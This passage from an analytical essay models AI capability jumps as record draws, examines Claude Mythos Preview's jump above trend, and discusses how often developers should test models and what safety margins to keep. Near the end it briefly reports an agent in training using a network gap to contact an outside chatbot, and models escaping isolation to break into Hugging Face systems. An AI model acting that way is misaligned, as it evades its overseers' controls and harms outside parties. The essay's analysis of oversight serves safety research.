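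### Gaps that do not grow

The dates of the records are harder to reconcile with the model. If attempts arrive at a constant rate and come from a fixed distribution, the earlier formulas for record times imply that gaps between records should grow by a factor of about *e* each time. Erdil and Sevilla explain why the gaps grow. Beating a record in the top 10% of the distribution takes ten attempts on average. The new record will on average be in the top 5%, so beating it takes twenty more. Some records land much further out, which raises the long-run factor from 2 to *e*.

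If records were the best of many draws, a benchmark whose first improvement took a week would typically take more than 3,000 years to produce its thirteenth. In the data, the gaps between improvements stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. Erdil and Sevilla considered the mismatch so obvious that they did no statistical test. Skipping the test is reasonable for speedruns, but less so for any single benchmark, because the average benchmark had fewer than four improvements and the gaps vary greatly.

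Berdahl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from histories containing 5,278 records. Almost none of the histories resembled simulated draws from a fixed distribution, and records in technology tended to come faster over time. They also point out that record holders are not interchangeable, since four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault. A successful family of AI models could likewise set most of the records on a benchmark, and its successive versions would not be independent draws.

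### More searching, or more combinations

Economists had already met this problem with inventions, and their standard reply is that the number of draws grows. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) tries to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the model, researchers draw new techniques from fixed distributions. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), a technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for the same product, so each patent is a record. As techniques improve, each new record takes more draws, and a steady flow of patents therefore requires a growing amount of research.

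Productivity also has to grow at a constant percentage rate. Kortum shows that this requires a power-law tail, because each patent must improve on the technique it replaces by a constant percentage on average.

The economist Charles Jones wanted to avoid assuming such a heavy tail. In his model, ideas are recipes that combine ingredients, and *N* ingredients make 2^*N* possible recipes, so twenty ingredients give about a million recipes and forty give about a trillion. If the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated grows exponentially, the number of draws grows so fast that the best recipe improves exponentially even with a normal or exponential tail.

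His theorem connects the number of draws *K* to the best draw so far, *Z*:

*K* × P(next draw exceeds *Z*) → an exponential random variable with mean 1

After a thousand draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is therefore about one in a thousand, multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. The theorem holds for any continuous distribution whose tail falls steadily. It shows how fast the number of draws must increase for the best value to grow at a constant percentage rate.

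| Tail of a single draw | Growth in the total number of draws |
|---|---|
| Log-Pareto with exponent 1 (heavier than any power law) | A constant number each year |
| Power law | Exponential |
| Lognormal | Faster than exponential: e^((*gt*)²), where *g* is a constant |
| Normal or exponential | 2^*N*, with *N* growing exponentially |

The best value alone is not enough to tell these rows apart. The number of records can help, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. In Kortum's model, large new ideas arrive at a constant rate, while in Jones's, small ones arrive at an increasing rate. Jones cites rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as support for the second model. But the evidence depends on what one counts. Kortum counted only inventions first patented in the United States, and notes that including foreign ones would have produced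 a clear upward trend.

### A model that can fit anything

Assuming a growing number of draws removes the conflict over dates, but it leads back to Erdil and Sevilla's objection that a free choice of sampling rate and tail can fit any series of records. With independent draws, the *t*th record typically lies at a level that a single draw exceeds with probability of about e^(−*t*). One can therefore choose a tail that puts each observed record at that level, and a sampling rate that produces about e^*t* draws by the date of the *t*th record. This uses all the record sizes and dates to set the tail and the rate, so no data remain to test the model.

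The growing number of draws can still explain only so many records. The expected number of records depends on the total number of draws, regardless of when they happened. For a speedrunning category to have 50 records on average, players would need about 3 × 10²¹ independent attempts, far more than any community has made. Players learn routes and tricks from one another, so later attempts come from a better distribution. Counting combinations of ingredients as draws, as Jones does, would reach the same total with about 72 ingredients, but only if players had tried nearly every combination.

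Benchmarks are less clear-cut. The average benchmark had 3.6 improvements after its first result, about as many as expected from 54 draws. The most improved benchmark had 14 record results, and it would take about 670,000 draws to expect that many. But this was the highest count among 435 benchmarks, and a benchmark with a thousand attempts would reach 14 about 1% of the time. A published result may also be the best of many private runs. The benchmark records could therefore have come from a fixed distribution if the number of attempts grew quickly enough, but we can't tell from the records alone whether it did.

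### Counting the attempts

Kortum's explanation is testable because research employment is measured separately from patents. The equivalent for AI would be a dated log of all comparable runs, including failures, with their scores on a fixed test. A forecaster could then predict the number of records from the number of runs before looking at the best scores. The failures would show whether the centre of the score distribution had moved and how strongly the scores of related runs were correlated.

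The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. If the experiments were independent draws from a fixed distribution, they would produce about 7 records on average, and fewer than one in 10,000 such searches would produce 20 or more. If each improvement was a new best, the fixed-distribution model fits this search very badly. The agent learned from earlier experiments and kept modifying the same code, so its successes moved the centre of the distribution for later attempts, as in the earlier example of repeated selection. Some of the 20 improvements could have been lucky measurements, but together they also made training a larger model 11% faster.

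Open contests can provide larger counts. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest with more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. They tried to minimize prediction error on a fixed data set, using at most 16 megabytes for the model and its code and ten minutes of training on eight chips. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would give about 8 records in 2,000 submissions. Many more records than that would suggest that participants built on each other's work. The count would still miss any runs that participants never submitted.

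Outsiders have rarely counted the attempts behind commercial models. One exception is the 27 variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on how many each company can test. This would make the leaderboard fairer and give forecasters a count of attempts. However, the count would cover only variants submitted to one website, and several of them may come from one large training run.

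### Forecasting the upper edge

Zhang and colleagues don't need to know the number of training runs, because they forecast the 98th percentile of scores at each level of training computation instead of the best score. By contrast, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the highest score so far on each benchmark, so its curves can rise just because developers release more models.

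The data for the percentile forecasts come from about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, covering 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. Most of the models are modified versions of openly available base models, with more than 600 based on Llama 3 8B alone. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the 98th percentile to the logarithm of the computation used to train the base model. The fit penalizes a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models exceed it.

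They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The table gives the estimated 98th percentile for models trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

| Benchmark | 98th percentile | How the curve did on later models |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |
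| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Somewhat too low in the earliest test |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 53.9% | Too low, especially in the earliest test |

"Stable" means that the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This is a loose standard, because a share of 96% would mean twice as many models above the curve as intended. Using computation reduced the average error in this share only moderately, to 2.2 points from 3.6 for a single percentile that ignored computation.

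The curves held up fairly well on models that were not on the leaderboard, including some released as late as March 2026. They generally stayed above the best scores, except in mathematics. There, the upper edge of scores rose mainly among models trained with the most computation, with little sign of a general rise among those trained with less. The change was much larger in a separate analysis by model size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end in mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The two analyses may differ partly because newer models of a given size are often trained with more computation.

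Because these data include ordinary models, they can help separate drift in the distribution from additional draws. On the four stable benchmarks, the upper edge of scores at a given level of computation hardly changed from one period to the next, so new records on them probably came more from extra computation or more attempts than from better recipes. In mathematics, better recipes seem to have shifted the distribution.

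The method is less informative about individual jumps. Among 100 independent models trained with the same compute, there is an 87% chance that at least one exceeds the 98th percentile, and the curve doesn't indicate by how much. Zhang and colleagues note that a new type of training recipe could raise the curve, in which case too many later models would score above the old one. But a forecaster would need a fair number of such models to notice the change, and the first one might look like a lucky draw.

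The frontier also has far fewer models, and developers often do not disclose how much computation they used. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to public data on frontier models and found that scores on GPQA's hardest questions rose clearly with computation. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition showed no such pattern, so a curve based on computation would not help forecast the next record on those tests.

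## Claude Mythos Preview: a lucky draw, a larger model or a faster trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model's overall capability with a trend line through earlier Claude models. Anthropic has since compared several later models with the same line, so this is a good case for testing whether a jump was luck.

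### One scale for many benchmarks

Single benchmarks are poor at tracking progress over several years, because old ones become too easy and new ones have no history. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI combines many of them using item response theory, a method for comparing people who took different exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. In the standard version, the expected score is

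1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models' scores link those tests. The scale is arbitrary and is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no ceiling, and each extra point raises the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount.

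Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few tests link the private scores to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's. All index scores below are from Anthropic's version.

Anthropic calculates error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars measure how much a score depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much it would change with a second training run. They are probably also too narrow, because for a simple average of independent benchmarks, 80% subsets drawn without repeats vary only half as much as entirely new sets would. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

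### The size of the jump

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight frontier Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it.

By AI Impacts' measure, a jump of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten years it counts as substantial. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, and dating the jump from then would add about 1.6 points to it, though that version was weaker.

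The card for Mythos Preview describes the jump as a change of slope. Anthropic split the trend at one of the three preceding models, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the model chosen for the split.

Those ratios suggest that progress had become two to four times as fast, but a single step can produce similar numbers. If a step of *J* points arrives a time *t* after the split, and the trend otherwise continues at slope *s*, the ratio measured from the split to the new model is

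1 + *J*/(*st*)

The ratio depends heavily on how recently the split occurred. With *J* = 5.8 and *s* = 13.6, it is 3.6 for a split two months earlier, when Opus 4.6 came out, and 2.2 for a split four and a half months earlier, around the release of Opus 4.5. Anthropic cautioned that it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

### Why the largest jump looks rarer than it is

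People study Mythos Preview because it was so far above the trend line, and this selection makes chance seem a less likely explanation for the jump than it is. If new models are normally distributed around the line with a standard deviation of one point, a model 5.8 points above it looks like a 1-in-300-million event.

But eight models are too few to estimate the line or the scatter precisely. Assuming they are evenly spaced in time, a forecast for the ninth has a standard error of 1.27 points instead of 1. Because the scatter is itself an estimate, the calculation should also use a *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. With both adjustments, the chance becomes about 1 in 530.

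Other models could have attracted the same attention. If there were 50 independent opportunities, for example five releases from each of five developers on two indices, the chance that at least one result would be this far above its own trend line would be about 9%. No one knows the real number of opportunities, but the calculation shows that a result can be very unlikely for any one release and much less surprising across many.

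Anthropic partly checked for this problem. It refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had initially looked like a break in the trend. It also tried different data and methods, and the size of the upward bend varied significantly.

The system card contains a small example of the same kind of selection. While optimizing a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time. That was about two standard deviations below the median of about 7.58. The fastest of 160 normally distributed measurements would, on average, be 2.7 standard deviations below.

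Later models provide a fairer test, because nobody chose them for being above the line.

### What each explanation predicts

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, so a better recipe belongs on the list of explanations too.

| Explanation | Later models | A repeat of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky draw | Independent runs of similar size return to the old line | Scores lower |
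| Larger model | Models of the new size stay a fixed distance above the line, and smaller ones stay on it | Scores about the same |
| Better recipe | The step spreads to other sizes as they adopt the recipe | Scores about the same |
| Faster trend | The gap above the old line keeps growing, at several developers | Scores about the same |

Luck alone is a plausible explanation only if runs differ a lot. The line passes through released models, so it already includes what developers usually gain by picking their best run. Suppose each release is the best of ten runs with normally distributed scores. A release 5.8 points above the usual best would be a 1-in-100 event only if single runs had a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, which is more than three months of progress. Releases would then scatter around the line by about 2.2 points. Anthropic describes the earlier trend as steady, and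 Opus 4.7 was only one point from it.

Even if training runs ordinarily differ little, an ability that only a few runs learn could produce a jump. But an index built from hundreds of benchmarks would hardly move unless that ability helped on many of them.

### The models that followed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released on 9 June, gives both a score of 161.3. The two share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so they count as one draw. The highest-scoring snapshot of Mythos Preview got 158.9 in the same fit. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, a score of 162.0.

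The next table compares these scores with each explanation's predictions. The predictions use a score of 158.9 points in April, a jump of 5.8 points and the old slope of 13.6 points a year. The last two columns use the lowest and highest slope ratios.

| Model | Measured score (95% interval) | Return to the old line | Lasting step, old slope | Slope 1.86 times as steep | Slope 4.3 times as steep |
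|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 155.5 | 161.3 | 163.3 | 169.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | 158.6 | 164.4 | 169.1 | 182.5 |

Mythos 5 is where we would expect it to be if the Mythos Preview jump were a lasting step. Anthropic draws the same conclusion, describing the trend as the old one shifted up by that jump. The steepest slope is clearly wrong for these models, and even the mildest gives predictions that are slightly too high by September.

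Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret. Its score is 3.4 points above the old line, so about two-fifths of the original lead had gone, and its interval just includes the line. The starting score is uncertain by several points, and it may be slightly too high because it is the best of several snapshots (the winner's curse). Anthropic also refits the whole index for each card, which moves the older scores a little.

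A persistent lead could still be due to luck, because successors may not be independent draws. If Mythos 5 started from the pre-trained weights of Mythos Preview, any luck in that pre-training run would have carried over. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both smaller than Mythos Preview, came out after it but stayed on the old trend line. This is some evidence that Mythos was above trend because of its extra size. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the Opus 4.7 result this way in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

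But the next Opus model, Opus 5, did not fit this pattern. Anthropic gave it a score of 162.1, level with Mythos 5, and called it the first Opus-class model above the trend. Size alone could explain this if Opus 5 was much larger than earlier Opus models. Otherwise, it seems more likely that a better training recipe reached the Opus line a few months late, perhaps along with some training on the outputs of Mythos models.

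On this evidence, the best explanation for the jump is a lasting improvement from a larger model, a better training recipe or both. Either would have raised the capability of a typical training run, so competitors could match the jump without luck.

### A larger lead in cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by two or three months.

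Seven months is more than the five on Anthropic's general index, but some difference in this direction is expected. Anthropic had already singled out cybersecurity as the model's most striking strength, and a model usually jumps further in its best field than it does on average.

Part of the lead seems to have come late in development. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 on these tests, while the April version was much stronger. If both came from the same run, the run's initial weights cannot fully explain the lead. The later training may have used better methods, or it may have gone unusually well by chance.

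The improvement was also concentrated in a few tests. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs. A large change in one score can therefore come from a model learning to exploit a few bugs.

Evidence from real software is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws reported across 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that the increase may partly reflect a sharp rise in spending on the search, since Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use. More searching finds more flaws even if the model has not improved, just as more draws raise the best score.

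### Whether progress as a whole sped up

AI progress had already accelerated before April, although the Claude models released from April to September fit a one-time jump better than a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the public ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests.

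Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to past data and checked how well each predicted the scores of later models, mainly over the next six months. For the three accelerating measures, the best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI also interpolated scores between releases and reached the same main conclusions.

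The fourth measure, which gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. The other three cover mostly mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easier to apply. Anthropic's index rose in a nearly straight line from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, so whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the index and the developer.

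METR's time horizons give a longer comparison across several companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Time horizons grow about tenfold a year at the newer rate, compared with slightly more than threefold at the older one.

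The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by then and taken another 13 months to reach 27. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but a forecaster who kept using the older rate would have seen a series of surprising jumps, most of them because the assumed trend was too slow.

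A model can be above one trend line and on another. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", although Mythos 5 was above Anthropic's earlier trend line. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. This may be renewed acceleration or another one-time jump.

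AI models could cause a lasting acceleration by speeding up AI research. Anthropic doubts that this explains Mythos Preview, because the people behind the main advances said they made them without much help from AI. Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. However, the card for Mythos 5.1 mentions early signs of potential acceleration, so the explanation for the April jump may not apply to later models.

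### Forecast errors in one direction

If surprising results came from independent luck around a correct forecast, about half of them should be disappointments. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too low. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

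The chance that ten independent errors would all be in the same direction is 1 in 512. Real forecasts are not independent, because many people extrapolate the same trends. But if forecasters had underestimated drift, we would expect them to share this kind of mistake.

Selection among training runs is a weaker explanation because a trend fitted to past frontier models already includes its effect. It also cannot directly explain why forecasters underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

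The size of some forecasting errors also suggests that luck was not the main cause. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September, making the odds of a correct answer 33 times what he had predicted. In the repeated-training experiments described earlier, changing the seed usually changed broad scores by about a point or less.

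### The runs that could settle it

The most direct test would be to train Mythos Preview again from scratch, changing only the random seed. The second model should score about 5.8 points lower if the whole lead was luck, and about the same if the lead came from size or a better recipe. Testing both models on the same benchmarks would also remove much of the uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks, because that choice affects both scores.

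One repeat would probably be enough to distinguish these extremes. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A smaller contribution from luck would be harder to measure, since estimating the recipe's average score with a standard error of half a point would take four repeats. To separate the effect of size from that of the recipe, Anthropic would also need to train a model of the old size with the new recipe and one of the new size with the old recipe. Repeating only the reinforcement learning would cost less, but it could not detect luck in pre-training.

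Anthropic does not seem to have published any such training runs, but it has repeated a test in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The results had depended on which processor each attempt used, so Anthropic held the processor constant and ran about 30 new trials per model. Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times, while that of Opus 4.6 stayed near 30, so the gap between them more than doubled even though neither model had changed.

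Anthropic could provide some of the missing evidence without another training run by disclosing whether Mythos 5 started from Mythos Preview's weights. If it did not, Mythos 5 is close to a second draw, and its similar lead over the old line would suggest that luck explains little.

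## How often models should be tested if jumps are partly chance

Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. To catch a jump before people rely on a new model, a developer needs a rule for when to test. It could test at fixed intervals, after a set increase in training computation, at each new run or checkpoint, or whenever a model sets a new record on a proxy (a cheap test that stands in for an expensive one).

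### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | Jumps it catches | Jumps it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow ones, from steady drift | Sudden ones, until the next test date |
| Growth in compute | Those from larger models | Lucky seeds and better recipes at the same size |
| Each new run or checkpoint | Most jumps from training, including lucky ones | Gains after training, for instance from better tools |
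| New best on a proxy test | Any that raise the proxy score | Abilities that the proxy doesn't measure |

A calendar schedule for testing is easy to follow and requires no information about training. But if a developer tests every six months, an ability that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for three months on average.

Compute triggers assume that capability grows with computation. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, points out that developers can measure computation precisely, while the effect of a better algorithm or data set is much less certain. Some rules therefore use "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms and data as extra computation. The developer then has to estimate the size of these improvements before testing the model, and the measure still leaves out any gain from a lucky random seed.

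Hillebrandt suggests first trying any new recipe on a model trained with far less computation than the frontier model, and stopping if that model is already surprisingly good. In a full-size run, tests would become more frequent as the model approached the frontier. The small trial would catch a recipe that is better at every size, but could miss an ability that only larger models learn.

Testing every training run also catches jumps due to a lucky random seed, but a model can improve without a new run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that it therefore needs tests it can repeat frequently.

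A proxy test responds to capability itself, so it can work whether a jump comes from luck, model size or a better training recipe. But a proxy may not cover every capability. For example, prediction error on the training text did not reveal the clusters in the Qwen2.5 experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

### The rules now in force

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The old policy also required a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it lacked techniques for predicting one confidently. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities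 improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, now commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

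These are deadlines for publishing analyses, and the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion. If an internal run happened to produce a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for, the 30 days would not start.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its rules on a model's capabilities and on who can use it. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

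In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the review covers both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. More tests follow before public release, and outsiders run some of them for the most capable models.

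Stage reviews ensure that a model is checked again before it gets wider access, but it could acquire an ability long before the next review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and constant monitoring. In September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Such monitoring can detect an ability only if the model uses it.

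Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, a schedule much like Anthropic's. The company later replaced these fixed intervals with regular testing and alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model could reach a critical level between tests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, address how often to test.

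Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers run lighter tests at suitable points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development, and do a full assessment before release. They also generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. For most risks and methods, the code considers at least 20 business days an appropriate testing period, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Developers who sign the code must also define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached, which raises the question of how large the margin below that level should be.

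### A safety margin between tests

Suppose that *N* runs have finished by one test and a total of *aN* by the next, so that (*a* − 1)*N* are new. Assume that all scores are independent Gumbel draws with scale *b* and the same centre.

Multiplying the number of Gumbel draws by some factor raises the best score by *b* times the logarithm of that factor. The old best plus a margin *x* therefore has the same distribution as the best of *N*e^(*x*/*b*) runs. The chance that the new runs beat it is their share of the combined total:

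P(best new run beats the old best by more than *x*) = (*a* − 1)/(*a* − 1 + e^(*x*/*b*))

With no margin, this is (*a* − 1)/*a*, the record rate found earlier. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *b* ln(19(*a* − 1))

| Growth in total runs between tests, *a* | Margin for a 5% limit | Margin for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6*b* | 2.3*b* |
| 1.5 | 2.3*b* | 3.9*b* |
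| 2 | 2.9*b* | 4.6*b* |
| 4 | 4.0*b* | 5.7*b* |
| 10 | 5.1*b* | 6.8*b* |

For a Gumbel distribution, *b* is about 0.78 standard deviations. If runs have a standard deviation of one point, doubling their number between tests requires a margin of 2.3 points, and quadrupling it requires 3.2. Any shift in the centre of the distribution is added in full, so if the typical new run is also three points better, the margin for a doubling becomes 5.3 points.

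The formula depends on the number of runs, not on how much computation they use. Suppose ten runs have used one unit of computation each, and the developer spends another 30 units before the next test. If the new runs are the same size, there are 30, so *a* is 4 and the margin is 4.0*b*. If each new run uses ten units, there are only three, so *a* is 1.3 and the margin is 1.7*b*. Total computation has quadrupled in both cases. The larger runs would probably have a higher centre, but the developer must estimate that shift separately. A rule based on the computation used for the largest single model would not require testing any of the 30 smaller runs.

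Developers can also use the formula to schedule tests. If the best model so far is a distance *d* below a dangerous level and the centre stays fixed, the next test is due when the total number of runs has grown by a factor of 1 + e^(*d*/*b*)/19. At a distance of 4*b*, a developer can nearly quadruple its total runs before the next test. At 3*b* it can double them, and at *b* it can add only 14%. For a developer with ten full-scale runs so far, 14% is 1.4 runs, so it would have to test nearly every new run.

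The 5% limit is an average over good and bad luck in the earlier runs. If the best score so far was low for that many runs, the next batch is more likely to beat it by a lot. For example, when *a* is 2 and the old best is at the 5th percentile for the best of *N* runs, the chance of exceeding the 2.9*b* margin is about 15%.

The margin also depends on the tail, which developers can estimate only roughly. If the tail follows a power law, the margin becomes a ratio, (19(*a* − 1))^(1/*α*). In the earlier time-horizon example, *α* was 2, so the margin for doubling the number of runs is a factor of 4.4. If a developer's best model has a ten-hour horizon, the dangerous level would then have to be at least 44 hours.

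A margin calculated from ordinary runs does not cover an ability that only a few runs learn. Even if a hundred runs all fail to learn it, the chance that any given run will learn it could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, another hundred runs would include at least one success 95% of the time.

The tests can also make a model look further from the dangerous level than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Optimal stopping* that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. A developer would have to widen the margin by the size of that underestimate.

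### Testing during a run

Because an ability can appear at a random time within a run, a test of the finished model may come long after the model learned it. If a run lasts 90 days and the ability is equally likely to appear on any of them, testing only at the end means an average delay of 45 days before the ability is found. Testing every ten days reduces the average delay to five days. A model that lacks the ability halfway through a run may also learn it later. In the earlier example, where 9.5% of runs have an ability by the end, this happens in 4.9% of the runs that lack it at the halfway point.

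The delay matters because a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the incident. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise describes risks as emerging during development.

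OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait for each checkpoint. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until at least ten days after the developer filed a fingerprint of its weights with an auditor. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

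Under this proposal, training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Any rule that makes submitting a checkpoint burdensome has the same problem.

### Why one clean run does not clear a recipe

If 10% of runs with a given recipe learn a dangerous ability, a single run will lack it 90% of the time. A test that doesn't find the ability in that run is good evidence about its weights but weak evidence about the recipe. Ruling out a 10% chance of learning the ability, at 95% confidence, takes 29 runs in a row without it, and ruling out a 1% chance takes 299, by the earlier calculation for repeated failures.

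No one can do that at full scale, so developers should treat each repeat of a recipe as a new model, even if only the seed has changed. The same applies when a developer repeats reinforcement learning from a base model that has already passed its tests. Publishing a recipe adds to the problem because other groups can use it. If each run has a 1% chance of producing the ability and 50 groups each do one run, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 39%.

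### False alarms and a second test

Testing more runs also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 100 runs, none of which has the dangerous ability, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The developer should expect five false alarms on average and is almost certain to get at least one. Staff who see false alarms regularly may stop taking them seriously.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real jumps. Suppose the test noise is normally distributed and a real jump is three times its standard deviation. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the jump 91% of the time. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 runs to 5%, the rate per run has to fall to about 0.05%, and the test then detects the jump only 39% of the time.

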